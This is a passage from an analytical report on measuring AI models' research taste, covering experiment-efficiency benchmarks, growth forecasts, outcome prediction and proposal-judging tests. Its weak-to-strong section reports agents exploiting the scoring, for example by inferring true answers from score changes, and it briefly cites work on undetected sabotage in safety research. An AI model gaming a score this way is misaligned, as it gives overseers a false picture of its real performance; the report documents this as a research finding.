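| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| Best human expert | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |

Opus 5.5's estimated efficiency is 2.3 times the experts', and it is the only model in the standard setup with an interval entirely above 1. It refused to do one of the eight tasks, but its figure barely changes when all scores are recalculated on the other seven. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. An unusual task shifts all the models together, so the trend across models is more reliable than any one model's figure.

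An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an expert's run cost $9,123, nearly all of it salary. A company could therefore buy about 32 attempts by the model for the price of one by a person. Longer thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first, it became about 1.4 times as efficient and cost 53% more, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. In the transcripts, the model now often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, and read more widely. These are general habits of careful reasoning, close to the metacognition that Johnson and colleagues associate with well-structured tasks. If the gain is real, it is weak evidence that such habits improve experimental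 taste without new knowledge of the field, because the extra thinking time could also explain it.

### Two trends from the same runs

Since December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores from the same runs have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in pace.

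Diminishing returns can produce this difference. Suppose every Researcher's score rises with the fifth root of GPU hours, so that doubling the hours adds about 15%. A model that ends 10% above the expert will have passed the expert's final score after 40/1.1⁵ ≈ 25 hours. This gives it a multiplier of 1.6, or a gain of about 60% in compute efficiency. The same 10% lead would give a larger multiplier if the curve were flatter.

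The table suggests that it has grown over time. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, final scores rose 3.2-fold and the compute multiplier rose about 9-fold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, less than a year apart, scores rose only 1.6-fold but the multiplier rose 8-fold. An expert's last ten or twenty hours on a task may add very little, so a model that slightly beats the expert's final score will often have overtaken the expert many hours earlier. Some of the acceleration since December 2025 could come from models reaching this flat part of the curve, rather than from faster improvement in their judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn also rescored the runs as if they had ended sooner, where the curves should be steeper. With these shorter budgets, the multiplier took longer to double and final scores doubled faster, as expected if this explanation is right.

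The faster trend is still more relevant to a company that wants a known kind of improvement with less computing. Final scores, on which Opus 5.5 is 14% ahead of the best expert, matter more to a company that wants a result nobody could have reached, however much they spent.

Models' ability to predict results has improved more gradually. This ability matters because a researcher who could predict every outcome would hardly need to run experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs, given the experiments that came before. Guessing that the last score will repeat gives an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between training runs makes an error below 0.21 unattainable. The best models have closed about half of that gap, with the error falling by 0.05 a year. On this trend, models will not close 90% of the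 gap until late 2030.

### How the models work, and where experts are better

Older models mostly found one working solution and then adjusted its settings. Recent models keep making progress for longer. GPT-5 improved its chosen submission after the thirtieth GPU hour in 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

Experts remain better at judging whether a result is meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later disregarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Repeats matter because the best of several noisy results looks good even when nothing has improved. If ten variants are equally good and the noise is normally distributed, the top scorer will on average appear about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. Experts also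 tended to change one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into each experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

Opus 5.5 beats the experts overall, so habits like these can't lower its TasteVal score much. TasteVal's scoring is quick and has little noise, and a Researcher who misreads one result soon gets another. The same mistake would do far more harm if the next step were a training run lasting months.

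To find out whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 official submissions into four classes. *Tuned* submissions follow a known recipe, *Composed* ones combine known components, *Modified* ones change the structure of at least one component, and *Invented* ones contain a structural component that isn't in the literature. Fable 5.0 classed no submissions as Invented, and a search of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs found none either.

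The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. So this test gives no evidence that people are more inventive than models, though forty GPU hours on a set problem may give anyone little reason to invent. The models' less efficient runs mostly produced Tuned submissions, while in every group of runs above half the experts' efficiency, most submissions were Composed. Doing well on TasteVal seems to depend largely on combining published ideas well. That skill could stop being enough if further progress needs ideas that nobody has published.

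### Taking away the score

Frontier research seldom comes with a clear score, so researchers usually have to devise their own imperfect measure of progress. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote versions that hide the metric, the validation data and the validation scores. The Researcher is told that a hidden score exists and has to infer from the task description what counts as good performance.

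Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both roughly halved, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. No expert attempted these versions of the tasks, so the multipliers still compare the models with experts who could see their scores. This comparison understates how well the models would do against people working under the same conditions.

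Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often assembled them from public datasets that it thought would resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden scores poorly. In these runs, the newer model was better at deciding what to measure, which is closer to wisdom than tuning against a given number is.

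If hiding the score halves the multiplier but doesn't change the trend, then hiding it sets models back by about three months of progress. The similar drops in the two models are consistent with this, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures of AI ability, seemingly beginning with the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Even when the score is hidden, someone has chosen the TasteVal problem and knows what a good answer looks like.

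### Putting the trend into the growth models

The AI Futures Model and the analysis by Cunningham and colleagues both depend on how quickly taste improves as AI systems become more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate this rate by plotting the compute multiplier against the ECI. The multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2, compared with every 15.7 before. They describe their projections from this trend as naive extrapolation rather than forecasting.

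The analysis of the AI Futures Model starts from the parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, was using in August 2026. With those parameters, taste doubles about every 8 points. Changing the 8 to 4.6 raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

The substitution assumes that the rate since December 2025 will continue and will hold for frontier research, where experiments are far larger and run in parallel. It also assumes that problem selection and the other parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out improve as quickly. The 4.6 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 8.8. The upper end is slower than the figure Kokotajlo was already using, so the measurement can't rule out that the substitution makes no difference.

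The forecast also depends on what "twice the taste" means. In the AI Futures Model, doubling taste doubles research effort. TasteVal's multiplier fits this, because Jaffe and Sherburn define a researcher with a multiplier of 2 as one who finishes the same work in half the time on the same hardware. But they also say that doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the available compute, and in the model, once coding is abundant, twice the compute gives only about 1.6 times the research effort. If a multiplier of 2 means the effect of twice the compute, taste would double every 7.1 points, close to the 8 in Kokotajlo's parameters, and the forecast would barely change.

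On these tasks, the trend can't continue for long in its present form. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in 40 GPU hours, or roughly one every 1.7 GPU hours. A model with experiments of that length and a multiplier of 24 would match the best expert's final score on its first experiment. Opus 5.5 is between three and four doublings away from this, which is ten months at the current pace. To continue the trend beyond that point, models would have to run shorter experiments or improve on final scores, which have grown more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn can extend the scale by comparing later models with stronger reference models, but a Researcher will always need at least one training run to reach any score.

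The second substitution concerns self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues left taste out when they estimated that research effort rises 9% per ECI point, against a threshold of about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. A doubling of effective experimental compute every 4.6 points is a gain of about 15% per point (ln 2/4.6 = 0.151). This alone is just below the threshold of 0.154, even if all research spending went on experiments. But more capable AI systems also do more research work with each unit of the compute that runs them. Jaffe and Sherburn find that with both effects, progress would be self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for this second effect.

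That conclusion assumes a fully automated laboratory, where AI directs every experiment and none of the research budget goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the plausible range, and nowhere in that range once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Experiments and staff are both large expenses at today's AI companies, so the result describes a possible future. The calculation also assumes that the second effect doesn't already include better choice of experiments. If it does, the calculation counts part of the gain twice.

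### Whether this counts as taste

Someone could accept all of these measurements and still object to calling this "research taste", on the grounds that the models are optimizing a number somebody else chose, and the hard part of research is knowing which number is worth optimizing. Lambert (2026) writes that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard" in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, an essay about AI benchmarks in general.

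Jaffe and Sherburn concede most of this. They say TasteVal covers only the experimental part of taste, that they deliberately made the tasks easy to verify, and that the best submissions came from "shallow and moderate optimization". They also rated their tasks on METR's 16-factor messiness scale. The average was 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for the tasks in METR's first time-horizon study, but TasteVal's tasks lack some of the factors that matter most in frontier research, such as coordinating with others in real time.

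Choosing experiments well is arguably a form of taste even when the results can be scored, because most research within a company consists of improving something that somebody has already decided to measure, and people who do this well get a reputation for taste. Whether to call it taste matters mainly in forecasts, which have to use a measurement of one part of taste to represent the whole.

The models' efficiency may also come from knowledge of the literature rather than better judgment. Because the Coder and the compute are the same for everyone, a gap between two Researchers must come from what they asked for and how they read the results. This is an advantage over tests in which one agent does everything and better code can be mistaken for better judgment, but it doesn't separate judgment from knowledge. An expert had at most 16 hours to read up on the field before starting, while a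 model has been trained on a large part of the machine learning literature and can recall a suitable component at once. If recall explains most of the models' advantage, then training a model to reflect carefully on ends and risks would add little to its multiplier, and the argument that wisdom speeds up capabilities would be somewhat weaker. A test could settle this by giving the experts a good literature assistant, or by setting problems that the literature doesn't help with.

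Tests of this kind will probably get harder to build. Drawing on METR's evaluations of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### A safety problem with a score

AI agents have also done well on weak-to-strong supervision, a scored problem from safety research. The problem is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

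The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. For example, a weak teacher might be right 60% of the time, and the strong model 80% of the time when trained on the true answers. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak teacher's labels instead, it has recovered three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used small open-weight models as both teacher and student, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

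Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and posting their findings to a shared forum, and recovered 97%. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

This is a much looser comparison of taste than TasteVal. The researchers adapted existing methods, while the agents were free to try anything and had many more working hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the scores came from the same test data that decided the final result. So the experiment shows that agents can make rapid progress on a well-specified safety problem, but it can't show that they chose experiments better than the researchers did.

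People also supplied some of the judgment. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as looking inside the strong model or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. They still recovered almost three times as much as the human baseline, but well short of 97%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did less well than agents left to themselves, which ran a small test of an idea before committing to a full training run. A long list of specific ideas prepared in advance also did badly, because many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work.

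The agents' best method partly carried over to new subjects, recovering 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78, so the method that reached 97% may never have been tried on the production system. The method that was tried relied on the strong model's own first guesses about which reply was better, and on production data those guesses were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting the guesses might have worked. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit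 peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

Some of the agents' ideas exploited the scoring. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed a single prediction and inferred the true answer from whether the score rose or fell. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and they disqualified the results. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, about ten over hundreds of hours. TasteVal's auditor, by contrast, flagged none of the leading models' official submissions, and its Researchers never see the test score they are trying to raise.

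Anthropic suggests that running many quick experiments may make up for a lack of taste, since agents may stumble on ideas that a gifted researcher would have seen at once. In this study, each training run took less than two hours on small models, and every idea received a score. Volume is a much poorer substitute for taste when a single trial occupies a large cluster for weeks, or when nobody can score the outcome. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. The company expects the scarce skill in alignment research to become designing evaluations that agents can't game, and people did all of that work in this experiment.

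## Training models to predict which experiments will work

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction because a researcher who can predict some results can save the budget for experiments whose outcomes are still uncertain. Several groups have tried to give language models this ability, either by training them on past experiments or by including records of those experiments in their input.

### What a good prediction is worth

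Suppose a team is deciding whether to include a change in its next large training run. The change is worth $1,000 if it helps and costs $1,000 if it hurts, and a small experiment that settles the question costs $127. If the team thinks the odds are even, adopting the change untested has an expected value of zero. If it tests first, it adopts the change only when it helps, which has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 before paying for the experiment. The information is therefore worth $500, which is more than the experiment costs, so the team should run it.

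Now suppose the team is 95% sure the change helps. Adopting it untested is worth 0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $1,000 = $900. Testing first raises this to $950, a gain of only $50, which is less than the experiment costs. In general, if *p* is the probability that the change helps, the information is worth $1,000 times *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. The experiment is worth running only when *p* is between about 13% and 87%, and a better forecaster can give more ideas a probability outside that range.

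Using forecasts to decide which experiments to skip works only if the forecaster is calibrated. If the team is right only 80% of the time when it says 95%, the experiment was worth $200 and skipping it was a mistake.

Prediction also helps a team search through many ideas. If one idea in five works, a team that tests at random needs five experiments per success on average. Suppose a predictor approves 80% of the ideas that work and 20% of those that don't. Out of 100 ideas, it approves 16 good ones and 16 bad ones, so the team needs two experiments per success instead of five, a compute multiplier of 2.5. According to *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, having Claude Opus 5 score 16 candidates costs about $6.30, compared with $127 of GPU time for a typical experiment in that study.

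### Why past experiments are good training data

*MLE-World* (2026) trains a language model to predict the output of machine learning programs. Every program that a research agent has run provides one training example, with the code and conditions as the question and the logged result as the answer. Nobody has to grade anything, and failed runs are as useful for training as successful ones. Developers can therefore train a model on experiments much as they train it on mathematics problems, by rewarding correct answers. AI companies produce these experiment records every day in their ordinary work.

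Problem selection is a harder skill to train because it leaves no comparable record. A company that picks one research program never learns what the rejected one would have produced.

### What targeted training adds

The first large test of this idea used published papers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two competing methods, without the results, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better method in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. With a tool for finding and summarizing related papers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77% on 1,585 new ones, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

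The trained system beat human experts by only seven pairs on a small test. Of 45 pairs about language models, it got 29 right (64.4%), while majority votes of five experts got 22 (48.9%). The best expert on each topic, picked after the fact, got 27. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, whose results could not have leaked, the system got 21 right, which is not clearly better than guessing.

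The training built on the model's existing knowledge. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on the same data, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. GPT-4.1 learned from answers alone but not from its own written reasoning. When Wen and colleagues trained it on explanations that had led it to correct answers, it scored 48%.

A small model can learn the task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of methods from public leaderboards for language tasks. It scored 77.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.1% without that training. The training and test pairs came from the same leaderboards and the same years, which probably raised the trained model's score.

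Mule and colleagues also trained versions that had to reason before answering. The version that did best on unfamiliar data often gave empty justifications, such as that one method was "more recent" when neither description had a date. Its predictions were something like a researcher's hunches, which it could not explain. This kind of training can evidently improve prediction without improving the metacognition that Johnson and colleagues consider central to wisdom.

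Models can also be trained on citation data. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers matched by field and period, and trained models to predict from titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. A 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model also got better at predicting which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores, so it had learned more than how to predict citations.

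Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. Three other language models rated the resulting ideas above those of the untrained version about 80% of the time, but nobody ran the experiments. Papers are cited for handy tools and fashionable topics as well as for sound results, so the judge may partly have learned what is popular. The study is therefore more relevant to choosing problems than to forecasting experiments.

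### What models can predict without it

Strong general models can already predict experiment results fairly well. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight small machine learning problems, then asked five models to predict the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction in which the score would move for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (*R*² = 0.49). The weakest model, Kimi K3, got 69% of the directions right, with an *R*² of 0.13. More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's *R*² from 0.35 to 0.49 but did little for the two weakest models.

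The experimenters asked for half of the changes to be designed to worsen the score, so that the results would vary widely. In real research, every proposed change is meant to help, so their results differ less and the changes are probably harder to rank.

Bansal and colleagues give a formula for how much this accuracy helps. If predictions and results are normally distributed, the model's top-ranked idea will on average beat the average idea by √*R*² times as much as the best idea does. For Opus 5.5, this is √0.49, or 70%. The best of sixteen ideas is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the model's first choice would be about 1.24 above it. A team that tested ideas at random and kept the best would need between five and six experiments to do as well. A mediocre forecast can therefore save a lot of compute when there are many candidates.

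The predictions of all five models in the same study are, if anything, slightly too extreme, although the study concludes that the models underestimate large changes. It bases this on the fact that Opus 5.5 predicts only about 1.2 standard deviations for a change of two. A good forecaster with incomplete information should hedge like this. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the slope of its predictions against the results equals *R*². Opus 5.5's slope is 0.61, which is higher than its *R*² of 0.49, and when it predicts a change of one standard deviation, the actual change is about 0.8 on average. The other four models show the same pattern.

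The savings are smaller inside a working research agent. Foster and colleagues built *research preference models*, which are language models that compare candidate experiments and pick the one to run. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidates, and the preference model compared them in a knockout tournament, with access to the code and scores of earlier solutions. The same open-weight model, with no special training, wrote and judged the candidates, so a stronger judge can't explain the gains.

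On twenty tasks, with 24 hours of GPU time for each, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 is the best published result. A second version, which ran pilot experiments of up to five minutes before choosing, reached 0.729. Both versions matched the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours, roughly 1.6 times as fast.

Foster and colleagues also ran every candidate, always kept the best and counted only that one against the agent's budget. Even this reached only 0.748. The version with pilots therefore achieved about 70% of the gain possible from better choices, and the version without them about 40%. To go beyond 0.748, the agent would need better candidates. Sourbut distinguishes between proposing good ideas and recognizing them, and a preference model improves only the recognizing.

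The pilots also show how much a little evidence can improve judgment. In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of candidates, three leading models working from the code and the search history picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time. Accuracy was 78.5% with five-minute pilots and 84.0% with four-hour pilots. The agents saved time by training on less data or for fewer steps, but the pilots became much less reliable when the agents dropped the learning-rate schedule.

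### What records of earlier experiments add

A *research world model* predicts the result of a proposed change in a particular research environment, which consists of a starting model, dataset, budget and scoring method. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, researchers at Amazon and several universities collected 2,653 experimental records from nine environments covering pre-training, post-training and inference. The experiments took almost 172,000 GPU-hours. The researchers then put the records into Claude Opus 5's prompt, without changing its weights.

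Across five environments, giving models the records raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of new changes from 0.51 to 0.77. Extra reasoning helped far less. In one environment, going from the lowest reasoning effort to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Of the 13 models tested in that environment, the worst with records beat the best without them.

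They next simulated a research campaign using changes whose results they had already measured. In each of eight rounds, the model chose three of sixteen new candidates to run. The best gain it found was 15.8% larger when it started with 244 records from the same environment than when it started with none. But producing those records took 244 experiments, about ten times as many as the 24 in the campaign. The method makes sense for a laboratory that already has the records or will reuse them many times. The researchers warn that it could concentrate advantages among organizations with large experimental archives.

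Predicted results can also replace real ones as a training signal. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to other language models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicted the proposals' results from past records, and the predictions served as rewards. The whole procedure used 200 real runs and cost about $56,000. They estimate that running every proposal would have taken over a million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

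Before training, the model's proposals made standard language models worse on average. After training, its proposals reduced their prediction error by 0.017 bits per byte of text. Proposals from GPT-6 Sol reduced it by less than 0.007, even with 300 records in the prompt. Training the same model only to imitate successful past proposals made it worse.

The procedure failed when the predictor received no new results. Training pushed the model toward proposals that the predictor overrated, and the predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance. Lin and colleagues avoided this by regularly running the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the records, which kept accuracy at 61% or more. Prediction still replaced most of the experiments.

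### How far the judgment transfers

Spillover depends partly on how far judgment transfers, and four of these studies tested models outside the setting they had learned from.

| Study | Learned from | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule and colleagues | Language-task leaderboards | Other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties | 46–49% for most trained versions; 46% for GPT-5 |
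| Mule and colleagues | Language-task leaderboards | The test set of Wen and colleagues | Up to 67.5% |
| Tong and colleagues | Computer science citations | Physics citations | 64.4% before training, 70.9% after; 81.2% when trained on all fields |
| *Language Models as AI Research World Models* | Records from four other environments | A fifth environment | Rank correlation up from 0.63 to 0.73; best gain up 11.6% in the simulated campaign |
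| Lin and colleagues | Other model families | The Qwen3 family | Average gain of 0.054, against 0.022 for GPT-6 Sol with records |

Judgment transfers, but mostly to similar tasks. The five environments in the fourth row all involve pre-training small language models, and the improvement was statistically clear in only three of them. In the last row, the trained model beat GPT-6 Sol from only 62.5% of the starting points, so a few large gains account for much of its lead.

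The benefit shrinks in fields further from the training data. Mule and colleagues' model led GPT-5 by 16 points on language tasks and by at most three elsewhere. Before training, it had scored below 13% on the other fields, far worse than coin-flipping, because its answers changed with the order of the options. Some of its improvement there came from learning to answer consistently, which has little to do with taste. In physics, training on computer science citations produced about two fifths of the improvement that came from training on every field.

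Records of experiments in other environments can also mislead a predictor that doesn't account for how the new environment differs. Variants of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights, had mostly helped in other environments, so a simple statistical method that copies the results of similar experiments predicted that one variant would improve the score by 0.018 in an environment called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant worsened the score by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without seeing any records, had predicted that the variant would worsen the score by 0.035.

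### What this implies for spillover

General ability, added records and targeted training all improve prediction, but only general ability has much to do with wisdom. Work on wisdom could help if it made models better calibrated or more careful reasoners. Opus 5.5 predicted better when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that better reasoning can help. In direct comparisons, though, records helped several times as much as reasoning.

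Some of the remaining skill is technical knowledge rather than wisdom. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests how well models predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. On noisy reward curves, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. About a third of the strongest language model's advantage came from reading the experiment's description and code. *Meta Models* (2026) uses a model built for tables of numbers, which predicted training results from past records and handled new kinds of training questions without being retrained.

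This weakens the case that wisdom would speed up capabilities research by improving prediction, since a company can instead train models on its own records. A wiser model might still learn more from the same records, so wisdom and such training could reinforce each other. No study has trained a model for wisdom and then measured how well it predicts which experiments will work.

None of these studies tested whether predictive skill transfers between safety and capabilities problems. Wen and colleagues come closest. Their data include methods for jailbreaking models (getting them to ignore their safety training), and alignment was one of the five topics in their comparison with experts, but the published results don't report these topics separately. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers and ten of the most capable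 models all predicted the results of six safety experiments poorly.

Researchers could run a first test with little new data by training one model on pairs of methods for improving capabilities and another on pairs from safety research, then testing each model on both kinds. If the safety-trained model did well on capabilities pairs, that would be direct evidence of spillover. If the capabilities-trained model did well on safety pairs, safety researchers could benefit from judgment that companies are training anyway. The test would require safety problems with measurable results, and researchers dispute whether safety benchmarks make good training targets. The method in *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) could make the test more precise. It stores lessons from training runs as written statements and scores each against real outcomes, so experimenters could apply the lessons to a new field without changing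 the model's weights.

The experiments in these studies were also far smaller than frontier training runs. The tests of transfer between pre-training setups used models with 100 to 190 million parameters, and each run in Bansal and colleagues' study had to finish within 15 minutes. Prediction would save the most money on frontier training runs, but these have the fewest past examples to learn from.

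## Tests of judging problems and proposals that have no score

Picking research problems and judging proposals are *hard-to-verify tasks*. Researchers can check a predicted training result against a log, but these tasks have no easily computed score, so people have to judge the results themselves or wait to see how the research turns out. To test a model on these tasks, researchers need a substitute for the right answer.

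### Substitutes for a right answer

In place of a score, researchers have mostly used what experts prefer, what a field later publishes or cites, and what a research team chose to do after its paper.

Expert preferences are quick to collect and can cover ideas that nobody has tried, but they can mislead because a proposal may sound better than it turns out to be. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites studies in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. Experts in one field may also share wrong assumptions, and a test that rewards agreement with them gives lower scores to anyone who correctly rejects those assumptions.

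Later papers and citations show what researchers did, but they also reflect fame and fashion. For *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how fast they gained citations over fifteen months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly at predicting the ranking from a summary of each paper's approach, even when told that only citations mattered. This is weak evidence of poor taste, because famous authors and large compute budgets may also attract citations, and nobody knows how well people would do. Every paper in the sample also had at least 20 citations, so the test couldn't show whether the models recognize an idea that will fail.

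Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, compared models' choices of research direction with those of papers' authors. For each comparison, they showed eight models the goal and main results of a recent machine learning paper, along with two directions the project could take next. The paper's authors had recommended one direction, and the other came from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders, and a choice counted as a match only if the model picked the authors' direction both times. Random guessing would match 25% of the time, and the models matched between 45.0% and 67.5% of the time.

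In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction in 61% of their answers. They saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have given them 50%. The best model, scored the same way, chose it about 75% of the time. Models may already be better than people at this test, though the pilot covered only 23 of the 80 pairs.

Agreement with the authors is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. A program that picked the direction with wording closer to the project description would match the authors on 80% of the pairs, more than any of the models did. The authors' direction is also only one reasonable choice. Researchers may recommend work that suits their own skills and equipment, or work they would rather leave to someone else. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' direction as the correct answer, and present their results as a description of what models prefer. On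 24 of the pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the other direction. When models disagreed with the authors, they often preferred scaling up a result or testing whether it generalizes.

### How far researchers agree with one another

The most careful test based on expert preferences comes from safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 project proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each proposal described a four-month project for two people in answer to a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for.

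Four researchers scored each set of three proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard their discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
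|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only when Baig and colleagues combined discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Discussion without the filter didn't help. Among the strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% to 68% with discussion, but there were only about sixty comparisons at each stage, so the rise could be chance. Averaging two discussion partners' scores without letting them talk gave 57%, which suggests that the conversation itself contributed something.

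The recorded discussions show why researchers disagreed. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal, unclear writing or not knowing about earlier work. More time would probably fix many of these, since the researchers had only about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes to discuss it. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Experiments could settle some of the factual disputes, but not how to weigh importance against tractability, which depends partly on which goals to pursue and so requires wisdom as well as taste.

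The proposals were also hard to tell apart. One model wrote all of them, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3. To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers preferred the same proposal in an estimated 77% of them.

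That figure is indirect. For many of the pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate may compare scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where an outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with that person.

A simple calculation shows how much disagreement limits what a benchmark can measure. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every researcher identifies it with probability *h*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement *a* is

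*a* = *h*² + (1 − *h*)²

which gives *h* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. Agreement of 77% means that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore match only 87% of the preferences in the benchmark. With the original 53% agreement, a perfect judge would match only 62%, and nobody could tell an excellent model from a mediocre one without an enormous number of pairs. If researchers share mistaken assumptions, their agreement overstates how often they are right.

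### How models compare with the researchers

Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the preferences in 60% of the 92 pairs, the highest score of 19 models. Random mistakes in the labels move every judge's score toward 50%, which makes the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers look smaller than it is. The same calculation puts Fable 5's true accuracy at 64%, against 87% for the researchers.

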